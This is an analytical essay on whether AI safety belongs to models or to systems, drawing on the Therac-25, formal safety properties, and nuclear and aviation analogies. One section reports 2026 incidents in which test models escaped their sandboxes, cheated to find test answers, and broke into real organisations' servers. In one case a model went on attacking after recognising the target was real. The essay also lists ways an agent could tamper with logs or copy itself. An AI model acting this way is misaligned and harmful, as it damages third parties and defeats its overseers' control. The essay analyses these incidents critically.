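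Two of the deaths followed treatment at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator there typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings. When the screen showed "beam ready", she turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose. It often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later.

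The manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and one reportedly said an overdose was impossible. The centre put the machine back into service. On 11 April the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake with another patient, who died three weeks later. The machine had treated more than 500 people over two years before the first of these accidents. By the formula for failure-free trials, 500 patients without an accident can't rule out an accident rate of about 1 in 170.

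The centre's physicist worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault reliably. It appeared only when somebody edited the prescription quickly, as experienced operators do. Two parts of the program were running at the same time. One had already read the first entry and did not read it again after the edit, while the other positioned the equipment for the corrected entry. The software did not check that both parts were using the same entry.

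Users of an older machine, the Therac-20, then looked for the same fault in it. Students trained on one at the University of Chicago, where the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class arrived, then gave no trouble for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses, and that the same programming error had killed the patients in Texas. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection.

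This case illustrates the third step well. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety belongs to the system and is "not a quality of the software itself". However, the comparison fully applies only to the fault behind the Tyler deaths. The Therac-25 had other flaws, and fixing each one as it was found did not make the machine safe.

The same case counts against the ambitious reading. In the Therac-25 as built, one programming error could turn a treatment into a fatal dose, and a better program would have saved both men. On the same page, Leveson and Turner write that "safety must be built into software", and that engineers must also make the system safe despite the software's errors. An engineer who followed only the second part of this advice could leave the error in the program and rely on the fuses.

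After a Therac-25 overdose at one hospital, the manufacturer modified the machine and wrote that its analysis indicated an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" in the hazard rate. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, trusted this claim. The physicist there recalled that when a patient developed a strange striped burn a few months later, the staff did not believe the machine could have been responsible.

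Engineers also have fewer purely mechanical barriers to fall back on now. In the 2017 retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them. If the interlock is itself a program, someone has to check whether that program works, and saying that safety lies outside the software doesn't help.

### Exact properties called safety

Computer scientists also use the word in a technical sense, in which safety does belong to a program. This use dates from Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Lamport had found programs with several parts running at once very easy to get wrong, and he wanted a way to prove them correct. He divided what had to be proved into two kinds of property, safety and liveness. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he describes safety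 as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. For the hospital's ordering software, "no stored order ever exceeds the limit in the table" is a safety property, and "every order eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property.

Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, gives the exact definition. A behaviour *b* is an infinite sequence of states that the program passes through, s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → …, and a property *P* is either true or false of each behaviour. A prefix of *b* is its first *n* states. To decide whether a prefix satisfies *P*, one imagines that the program halts there and remains in its last state for ever. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every behaviour *b*:

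*b* satisfies *P* if and only if every prefix of *b* satisfies *P*.

Any violation of a safety property therefore shows up after a finite number of steps. The program went wrong at the last step of the shortest prefix that breaks the rule, such as when it stored the excessive order. No finite record can prove a violation of a liveness property, because a reply might still come however long an order has waited.

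An engineer can often prove a safety property by finding an *invariant*, a statement that is true of every state the program can reach. The proof shows that the statement is true at the start and that every step the program can take keeps it true. If several parts run at once, the proof must also show that no part upsets what another depends on. For the Therac-25, the invariant would have been something like "the beam is never on unless the equipment is in position for the chosen mode". In the fault at Tyler, two parts of the program running at the same time broke that invariant at a definite step.

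So a program can be provably safe in Lamport's sense before anyone has decided which hospital will use it. This does not refute Snover, because Lamport's definition does not mention harm. The software newsletter Computer Things gives the standard example of a system that does nothing and therefore satisfies every safety property. A pacemaker whose program did nothing would also satisfy them, even though the patient could die.

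Safety properties become useful to a safety engineer once a hazard analysis has produced a constraint. If the program has the relevant information, someone may be able to prove that it never breaks the constraint. A language model often lacks that information. "Never write an email that helps a fraudster" is not a rule about the model's states, because whether the email helps a fraudster depends on an attachment the model doesn't have. Lamport's definition supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

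*Memory safety* has a closer connection with harm. A memory-safe program never reads or writes outside the areas of memory set aside for its data, and never uses an area after giving it up. Attackers can exploit such errors to make a computer run instructions of their own. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, write that these flaws have long made up the majority of critical security vulnerabilities, and have enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. Some programming languages, such as Rust, rule out most of them before the program runs. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system for the first time that year. (That is a share of the total, so it would also fall if other kinds of flaw became more common.)

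One Android flaw closely resembles the case of the two Theracs. An image decoder written in "unsafe" Rust, a mode in which the language makes fewer automatic checks, could write past the end of its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker might have used this to run code remotely, but Google caught the flaw before any public release. Further analysis showed that the part of Android that hands out memory to programs would have made the attack impossible anyway, but Google still fixed the decoder.

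That was sensible, because the next device to use the decoder might not have the same protection. Memory safety doesn't guarantee that a program is harmless, since a memory-safe dosing tool can still recommend a lethal dose. But an engineer can prefer a decoder that lacks the flaw without knowing how the owner will use the phone. Contrary to the ambitious reading, some properties of software raise or lower the risk in nearly every setting where people would use it.

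### Incomplete claims and category errors

Snover's comparison with numbers is also too strong. No added detail could give the number seven a weight, but "This disk is safe" makes sense once someone adds "as one of three copies of the patient records". The shorter sentence was incomplete, which is a much less serious fault.

Many useful descriptions depend on circumstances in this way. Arsenic in a sealed jar hurts nobody, and its effect on a person depends on the dose, but "poisonous" is still a good description of it. When engineers analyse a car part without knowing which vehicle it will go into, they state their assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever builds the vehicle has to check those assumptions.

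Snover's own method depends on such descriptions, because its first step is to understand the flaws of the components. Engineers can build a reliable store out of cheap disks because each disk comes with figures for its error rate and expected time to failure. Snover admits that AI models don't come with a usable specification, and he calls turning vague concerns about AI into measurements the most important unsolved problem in the field. Testers who count how often a model invents a drug dose are working on that problem, whether or not they call the work "safety". He objects mostly to the word, and to developers who hope that a good enough model will excuse them from designing the rest of the system.

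Ng makes a larger concession when he writes that an unsafe aeroplane is one with a large chance of mishap even when an attentive and skilled pilot is flying it. Cars, blenders and dialysis machines can also be unsafe because of how they are built. He thinks laptops are different, but a laptop whose battery catches fire is unsafe no matter what its owner types. "Laptop safety" sounds silly because most of the harm that people do with laptops has nothing to do with faulty construction, but that might not be true of AI.

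Ng's test for an aeroplane is whether it often goes wrong when a careful and skilled person uses it. This is a good test to apply to AI, but Ng doesn't try to show that AI would pass. One of his own examples of a harmful application, the unsafe medical diagnosis, could easily come from a faulty model that a conscientious doctor was using as intended.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe thinks they make several important points, but argues that safety is sometimes a property of the model, meaning that the model is sometimes the best place to intervene. At other times the best place is the system or the setting, and he finds blanket statements in either direction unhelpful. His claim is about where to intervene, so it could be true even if the five-step argument is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is close to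 his, since they say that training models to refuse some requests is important.

The case for building protections into a model is strongest when its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so any remaining protection must be in the model itself. Even that may not last, because users can retrain the model to remove it.

### Models that act

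The hot-dog example works because the system has only two possible outputs. Snover says it doesn't matter how smart the model inside is, and he is right about that system. Agents have far more ways to affect the world. They can run programs, open files and send messages, and one task may involve thousands of such steps. Two sets of incidents in 2026 make the comparison with a hard disk harder to defend.

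The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. They were running with reduced safeguards. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers, and that no human had told them to leave the test environment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, which OpenAI had described a day earlier, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

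Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The rate has little meaning outside these tests, which instructed the models to break into a fictional target and left out the safeguards that customers' versions have.

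Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. The company considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Leveson's theory fits the facts well, because a controller was acting on a false picture of the process it controlled. A first step toward preventing a repeat would be to close the connection, which doesn't require changing the model.

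OpenAI's case fits Snover's argument less well. The barrier was in place, but the models got through it using a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI attributes the incident to both the models' training and gaps in its safeguards, and is changing both.

The three Claude models also behaved differently from each other, although their settings were broadly similar. The oldest, Opus 4.7, identified the target as real in its reasoning and continued the attack. Mythos 5 correctly warned that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest, an unreleased Anthropic research model, stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. This is the reverse of the Therac case, where the same error was present in two different machines.

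If that pattern held up in a proper experiment, it would show that part of the risk comes from the model itself. The evidence so far is weak because each model faced a different scenario. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions, and it also has a commercial interest in finding that its new models behave better than its old ones.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay from the Future of Life Foundation that shares its title with a book by Leveson, accepts her view that safety is a property of systems. It argues that AI is nevertheless an unusual component because it can "act back" on the controls around it. Unlike a hard disk, an AI agent could search the system for weaknesses, tamper with the logs its operators rely on, or copy itself to a computer they don't monitor.

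This affects how risk is calculated as well as which words are used. In OpenAI's incident, the models that misbehaved also found the leak in the container, so the two failures were not independent. The stronger and more persistent a model is, the stronger its container has to be, so the engineer who designs the container needs to know about the model.

Such a model is still not unsafe by itself. It can do nothing without computers to run on, and OpenAI could have given it fewer tools or a more isolated network. A model that acts through tools is a component, but engineers have to treat it partly as they would an intruder.

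Agents also weaken the phishing argument. A model that only writes the email has no information about the attachment, but an agent that picks the victim, writes the message, takes over the account and steals the data has access to most of the scheme, so its developer can reasonably try to train it to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this kind of automation in 2024 and wanted testers to give early warning of it. Their argument still partly holds, because attackers can get around such a refusal by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces.

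### Safe by what standard?

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, has a different objection to calling models safe. Engineers verify a product by checking it against requirements, so some results must count as failure. A metal rod, for example, might have to carry a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range, and a rod that is good enough for one machine may fail the requirements of another. Manheim argued that language models had no comparable requirements. Testers tried known ways of making a model misbehave and reported what happened, but nobody had decided in advance which results would disqualify the model or where customers must not use it. He thinks that claiming to have verified a model's safety is meaningless without such a standard.

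Manheim and Snover contradict each other about components. Manheim accepts that a rod, which is a component, can pass or fail. He thinks "safe" could meaningfully describe a model if someone defined the term.

Manheim also claimed that a model released without a standard, a test and clear limits on its use is *unsafe*. A commenter objected, using the example of the metal rod. If a rod in a car meets a safety standard, the commenter argued, an identical car with an identical rod would be exactly as safe even if nobody had ever written the standard. The commenter agreed that it would be foolish to rely on the second rod, and far worse than foolish to take the same approach to a very powerful AI, but thought that calling every such model unsafe would mislead people. Manheim replied that his main concern was people's claims and their confidence in them.

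The objection refutes the further claim but not the original one. Whether a rod will hold is a fact about the rod, but telling a customer that it will hold is justified only if the evidence supports it, and the same applies to advertising a model as safe. The standard also has to be a good one, since any rod can pass a test that is easy enough. According to the commenter, attempts to define a "reasonable" standard eventually rely on common sense. Safety engineers have the same difficulty defining "unacceptable risk".

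### Which versions survive

The modest version of the argument is still sound. A claim that software is safe is incomplete unless it specifies a use and a setting, and the same is true of a claim that software is dangerous. A company that announces a dangerous model should therefore give the public the same details as one that announces a safe model, including what tools the model had and which safeguards were switched off.

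Narayanan and Kapoor's version also holds for the cases they mainly had in mind, where a model receives a single innocent-looking request and a person does the harm later. The charge of a category error does not hold, and neither does the laptop comparison if it means that how an AI model is built has no bearing on safety.

Some statements about models need less detail about the setting than others. One model can be safer than another, without being safe, if it does better in every setting that matters to the buyer. A decoder without memory errors, for example, is better than the same decoder with them. An "inability" argument may cover all settings. One reader of Manheim's essay, who otherwise believed that only applications can be unsafe, thought outside tests had supported such an argument for GPT-4. The reader took them to show that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways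 in any system that wasn't already dangerous without it. Developers will struggle to make this argument for models that have broken out of their test environments.

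## Comparisons with nuclear weapons and nuclear power

A company that calls its software dangerous should tell the public which use and setting make it dangerous. Comparing the software with a nuclear bomb lets the company skip that explanation, because everyone already knows what a bomb is for. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Politicians and executives have since used the comparison for quite different purposes.

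### Who makes the comparison, and why

Some people who compare AI with nuclear weapons mean it as praise. In November 2025 President Trump launched a government AI research programme, the Genesis Mission, with an order that likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Sam Altman had also mentioned the project on a podcast that July, but as an example of scientists looking at what they had made and asking what they had done.

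At Davos in January 2026, Amodei argued against letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China, likening it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Semafor, *Anthropic: China chip sales like ‘selling nuclear weapons to N.Korea’*, 2026). Nvidia is the largest maker of AI chips and a major investor in Anthropic. By September he was comparing the AI race with China to the Cold War and suggesting talks like those that limited nuclear arms (Kornick, *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War*, 2026).

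Two days after that report, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who broke a planned ban on superintelligent AI. An interviewer pointed out that illegal work on nuclear weapons carries the same sentence. Sanders said the analogy was exactly right and that AI's potential danger was "probably greater", according to CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*.

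Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the comparison between his company's chips and nuclear weapons. *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that he told Stanford students that a billion people have Nvidia's chips and that he recommends them to his own children, but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them. Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) that neither Huang nor Sanders seemed credible to him.

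### How an argument from analogy works

Suppose a house by a river flooded last winter. The house next door stands at the same height on the same bank, so its owner expects it to flood in the next big storm. This is an argument from analogy, and it has four steps:

1. The known case has certain features (low ground, near the river).
2. The new case shares them.
3. The known case has a further feature (it flooded).
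4. Therefore the new case probably has that feature too.

In *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse argued that shared features support an analogy only if they are connected, in the known case, with the feature someone wants to infer. A difference matters if it breaks that connection. Counting similarities is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy. Suppose one house flooded and someone infers that a similar house will too. The argument is no stronger if both have green doors, because a door's color doesn't affect flooding, and no weaker if one house is brick and the other timber. But a flood wall around the second house could defeat the argument completely.

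Huang pointed to a real difference in his remark at Stanford, but it rules out only the conclusion that nobody should own an AI chip. Amodei had made the narrower argument that the United States shouldn't sell the best chips to a rival, and governments restrict exports of many products that people use freely domestically.

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on a closer comparison. Enriched uranium also has good uses, Patel said, and Americans still don't send it abroad. Huang called this a "lousy analogy", but he then gave a better reason than he had at Stanford, that chips are something the Chinese "can make themselves". This does weaken the case for treating chips like uranium. Restricting uranium slows the spread of bombs because enrichment is difficult, and if China can easily replace Nvidia's chips, refusing to sell them achieves little. When Patel asked why Chinese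 companies then wanted Nvidia's chips, Huang answered that they were better. Huang thereby conceded that China would be worse off without them. How much worse off, and for how long, depends on how fast Chinese factories improve, which the nuclear comparison doesn't show.

### A bomb and a reactor

People who compare AI with "nuclear" technology often merge two arguments.

| | AI as a bomb | AI as a reactor |
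|---|---|---|
| The harm | Somebody kills many people on purpose | An accident in a plant that people want to keep running |
| Shared features | Great destructive power; rival states racing for it | Large benefits; rare but severe accidents; complicated machinery |
| What people infer | Keep the materials from adversaries; sign treaties and inspect | License operators; limit the risk of accidents |
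| Differences that might block the inference | A bomb has one purpose and needs rare materials, while AI has many purposes and a stolen model is a file | A reactor stays in one place and obeys well-understood physics, while a model can be in many places and its behaviour comes from training |

The word "safe" means different things for nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Weapons engineers call a bomb safe if it won't go off by accident, even though it can destroy a city when used deliberately. A safe reactor generates power without hurting anyone. A developer that compares AI to a bomb and also advertises its model as safe should therefore explain which kind of safety the model has.

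The institutions differ too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Altman's preferred model, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. It also writes safety standards, but national regulators license the reactors. Amodei's preferred model, an aviation regulator, has more in common with those national regulators.

Some real incidents resemble both a reactor accident and the use of a weapon. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, nobody had ordered it, so in that respect it was like a reactor accident. But the harm came from an attack, which the models could carry out only because they were good at attacking.

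*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics. Both have peaceful and hostile uses, and both could fail irreversibly. Makrehchi sees the main difference as how fast they spread. Fission requires rare materials and elaborate plants, while a model costs little to distribute once its weights are public, so treaties may not keep up.

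Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use the nuclear weapons comparison anyway, partly because nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust and checking each other's compliance. But their best example shows how much those checks depended on physics. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI, and that experts would disagree about what today's methods of looking inside a model had proved.

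This difference means we can't assume that inspectors could verify a treaty on AI as they verified treaties on missiles. It doesn't show that AI is less dangerous and, if anything, a dangerous technology is more worrying when nobody can inspect it.

### What researchers use the analogy for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. To be included, works had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing treaties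 to particular military uses of AI.

She sorted the 43 works by the problem they address. Some cover the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists foresaw the bomb and governments first tried to control it. Others cover strategy between rival powers. A third group proposes international institutions and treaties, often starting from the IAEA, though most of these works also stress how badly it would fit AI. The newest and most optimistic group is the main one concerned with reactors. It draws on nuclear power and other hazardous industries for ways to regulate AI domestically.

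Critics of the analogy list many differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is software, so it is hard to detect, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the bomb. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event like Hiroshima has settled the matter.

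Hatz's central finding is that much of the analogy remains useful despite these differences. Researchers take concepts from nuclear strategy, learn from what failed, and use old proposals to justify considering bold ones. She concedes that these uses require some similarity, though less than copying a policy would.

Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations, so she may well have left out papers by people who examined the analogy and decided it had nothing to teach. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how people who find the analogy useful use it, but they can't be used to estimate how often it misleads.

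Her examples also depend on similarity more than the finding suggests. One is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The proposal adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. In the AI version, no country tries to dominate the world with AI because its rivals would sabotage the project. This threat deters nobody unless rivals can notice such a project in time and do enough damage to stop it. The Cold War offers little evidence on either point, although its vocabulary carries over easily.

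The lessons from nuclear failures apply better to AI. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead. A plan to freeze AI development while one country is ahead could meet the same suspicion, because states would still be rivals even though software differs from uranium. The philosopher Toby Ord draws another lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. If secrets leaked despite that project's security, a company that plans to do its safety research behind closed doors at the last moment may find that rivals have caught up and left it no time.

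A comparison with nuclear weapons can help people imagine new policies for AI even if the two technologies have almost nothing in common. Statesmen once seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international authority, which proves that such ideas can be discussed. That discussion is not evidence that the plan would work for AI, and the plan didn't work for the bomb.

Hatz is right about the analogy as a source of ideas. But her finding doesn't support an executive or senator who says that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, because that is a claim about how similar the two are.

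### How reactor safety became something to check

The reactor comparison sets a higher standard for AI companies, because nuclear engineers made safety claims that outsiders could test, although it took them a long time. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that public safety depended on recognising every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents improbable enough, and protecting people if one happened anyway. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, engineers could not yet calculate the probabilities, so they defined hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and designed plants to withstand them. Nobody directly answered how safe was safe enough.

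In October 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk analysis for the most common type of American reactor. Analysts start with an event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follow it through the plant's defences. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, that emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and that the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material 1 time in 10. The core melts by this route once in 100,000 years, and a large release follows once in a million. Adding up the risks from all the routes gives the plant's total risk, provided the analysts have found every route and haven't treated linked failures as independent.

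A numerical safety target also needs to define the accidents it covers. In 1973 the regulator's staff suggested that a "serious" accident, meaning one that exposed people to more than a set dose of radiation, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Three years later the government's advisory committee on reactors proposed the same figure for accidents as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, which was a much weaker standard.

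After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee drafted a set of trial limits. Most paired a limit that no plant should exceed with a lower goal to aim for. For instance, a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than 2, for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. Estimates of deaths from a coal plant's pollution ranged from 10 to 200. The committee also suggested spending up to $1 million on further improvements for each cancer death avoided, and up to $5 million for each early death avoided.

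Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, put forward his own pair of limits. Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the everyday risk that people accept, and a design target of 10⁻⁸. In a town of 100,000 people, the upper bound would allow ten deaths a year and the target one death in a thousand years. (Starr's abstract also expresses the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which must be a slip, since 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million.)

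Starr deliberately left a gap between the two figures because he knew that risk calculations were uncertain. If a plant was designed for 10⁻⁸, the analysts could be badly wrong and the risk would still be below 10⁻⁴. He also wanted the plant's neighbours to receive benefits in return for the risk, and the operator to count those benefits as a cost of running the plant.

The NRC set safety goals in 1986, and its guidance was to use them in writing regulations rather than in licensing decisions about individual plants. One supporting goal was that damage to a reactor's core should occur no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

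Critics could challenge such figures because they could see the assumptions behind them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that the risk studies assumed plants always obeyed the safety rules, although more than a thousand violations were reported each year. The studies also assumed that the reactor vessel would never break, even though brittle metal had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close.

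The operating record provides another check. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 years in total, and the cores of five large ones had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown for every 3,000 years of operation, or three times the rate in the American goal. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet and Japanese plants were never subject to that goal. But nobody can make even a rough comparison like this for a developer's assurance that the risk from a model is "low".

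### Nuclear danger without nuclear limits

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers, and the safety organisations close to them, invoke the dangers of the nuclear age while discarding the limits on risk that era produced. Talk of an arms race with China then becomes a reason to adopt AI faster and check it less. Starr worked during a real arms race and had helped to develop the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. He still thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that in AI the people who build the technology make both judgments.

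Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone comes to at least 1% a year for every person alive, which is 100 times Starr's upper bound and a million times his design target. The estimate is a personal judgment about the whole field and is not based on a fault tree. Even so, a reactor would not get a licence if its own engineers believed it carried a similar risk.

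The complaint is unfair to some people who work on AI safety, since several works in Hatz's review call for limits set in advance. Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, for example, propose "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below a preset threshold. These are researchers' proposals, though, and a company can praise them without accepting a limit.

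The history of nuclear power also gives AI developers a partial defence. The first large American nuclear power station opened in 1957, 18 years before the Reactor Safety Study and 29 years before the NRC's final safety goals. Nuclear power therefore began without the numerical limits that Khlaaf and Myers West want AI companies to respect. An AI company could say that it is at the stage reactors had reached in 1960, when safety assessments relied on pessimistic assumptions and engineering judgment instead of probabilities. It would then have to accept the other conditions reactors faced at that stage, including an outside body with the power to refuse a licence.

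Another reply depends on whether the company is comparing AI with nuclear power or with nuclear weapons. Starr's limits were for accidents at power plants. No regulator set an acceptable yearly probability for nuclear war, so a developer who compares AI with a bomb isn't contradicting itself by not offering one. But if AI is like a bomb, access to it should be strictly controlled, which is hard to reconcile with selling it by subscription. Khlaaf and Myers West would reject the comparison because they regard AI as a tool for automating tasks and supporting decisions, not as a weapon in itself.

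### Japan's belief in absolute safety

The nuclear industry also used safety as advertising, most damagingly in Japan. For decades, utilities and officials assured the public, especially people who would live near reactors, that a severe accident could not happen. The Japanese later called this confidence the "safety myth". In 1993, a state nuclear corporation released a cartoon in which a cheerful character called Pluto-kun said plutonium was less dangerous than people feared, and a boy drank a glass of water containing it.

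The promise made it harder to prepare. Japan's 1990 design guidelines let companies ignore a long loss of all mains and backup power, on the grounds that power would soon be restored. The parliamentary commission that investigated Fukushima, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, reported in 2012 that regulators had told operators they need not consider such a blackout, then asked the operators to write the justification. From 2006 the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, knew that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but it did not raise the plant's defences, which were designed for about 6 metres.

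On 11 March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Some reactors had no mains or generator power for more than a week, and three of them melted down. Kurokawa's commission called the disaster man-made. The IAEA's 2015 report said a major cause was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Operators had accepted the assumption, and neither regulators nor the government had challenged it.

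According to the commission, TEPCO fought new safety rules because they would have interrupted the running of its plants and weakened its position in lawsuits. When a company has told the public and the courts that its product is already safe, any new precaution looks like an admission that it wasn't. The same reasoning would apply to many companies outside nuclear power, which makes it one of the sounder lessons to carry over to AI. But it applies to developers that claim their models are safe, not to those that warn of danger. A developer that has said openly that its models might escape can strengthen containment without embarrassment, and will find it harder to justify not doing so.

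## Comparisons with aircraft, bridges, medicines and biology laboratories

Amodei cites aviation to argue for a regulator, while Yann LeCun cites it to argue that people are worrying too soon. LeCun did some of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. That year he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. In both cases, he said, the technology had not been invented yet. 21st Century Chronicle quoted him as saying that turbojets later became "incredibly reliable and safe", and he expected the same of AI.

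### Jet engines before jets

On a slide reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun moved the date of the comparison to 1920 and applied it to research on aligning superhuman AI. CoinGeek reported that he also compared regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s.

Engineers can't work out the details of a machine's safety before they have a design. But 1930 is a weaker example for LeCun than it seems, because Frank Whittle, a British pilot, filed a patent for a turbojet that January. The mid-1920s are a weaker example still, because Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 and the US government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The government wrote those rules for propeller planes, and it already had a regulator when jet airliners arrived decades later.

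The argument also holds only if human-level AI is as remote today as jets were then. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In May 2026 he told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that fears of extinction were wrong and "extremely destructive". He may be right about the limits of language models, but those already on sale are powerful enough to need safety engineering. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a company test, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported.

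LeCun's other reason for confidence is history. In a public debate in 2023 he listed past fears that now look silly, including the idea that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. Such a list is prone to survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that made it through a selection. Suppose people raised the alarm about 100 inventions, 60 proved safe and stayed in use, and society abandoned the other 40 as too dangerous. Anyone who looks only at the inventions still in use will find 60 false alarms and may conclude that alarms are always false, even though 40 of the original 100 were right.

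Jets are among the technologies that survived, unlike airships. In October of 1930, the year LeCun chose, the British airship R101 crashed in France on its way to India, killing 48 people, and Britain abandoned its airship programme. It would have been very sensible to ask that summer how engineers were going to make airships safe.

None of this shows that AI is dangerous, and LeCun's conclusion could still be true. Most warnings about technology may prove exaggerated in a fair count, but a list of famous false alarms isn't one. It also leaves out the effect of the warnings. Jets became safe partly because many people spent their careers worrying about how they might fail.

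### What the crashes taught

In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it and hope it didn't blow up. He said airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and he expected AI to follow the same path. In a note added to his answer, TIME's editors said the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

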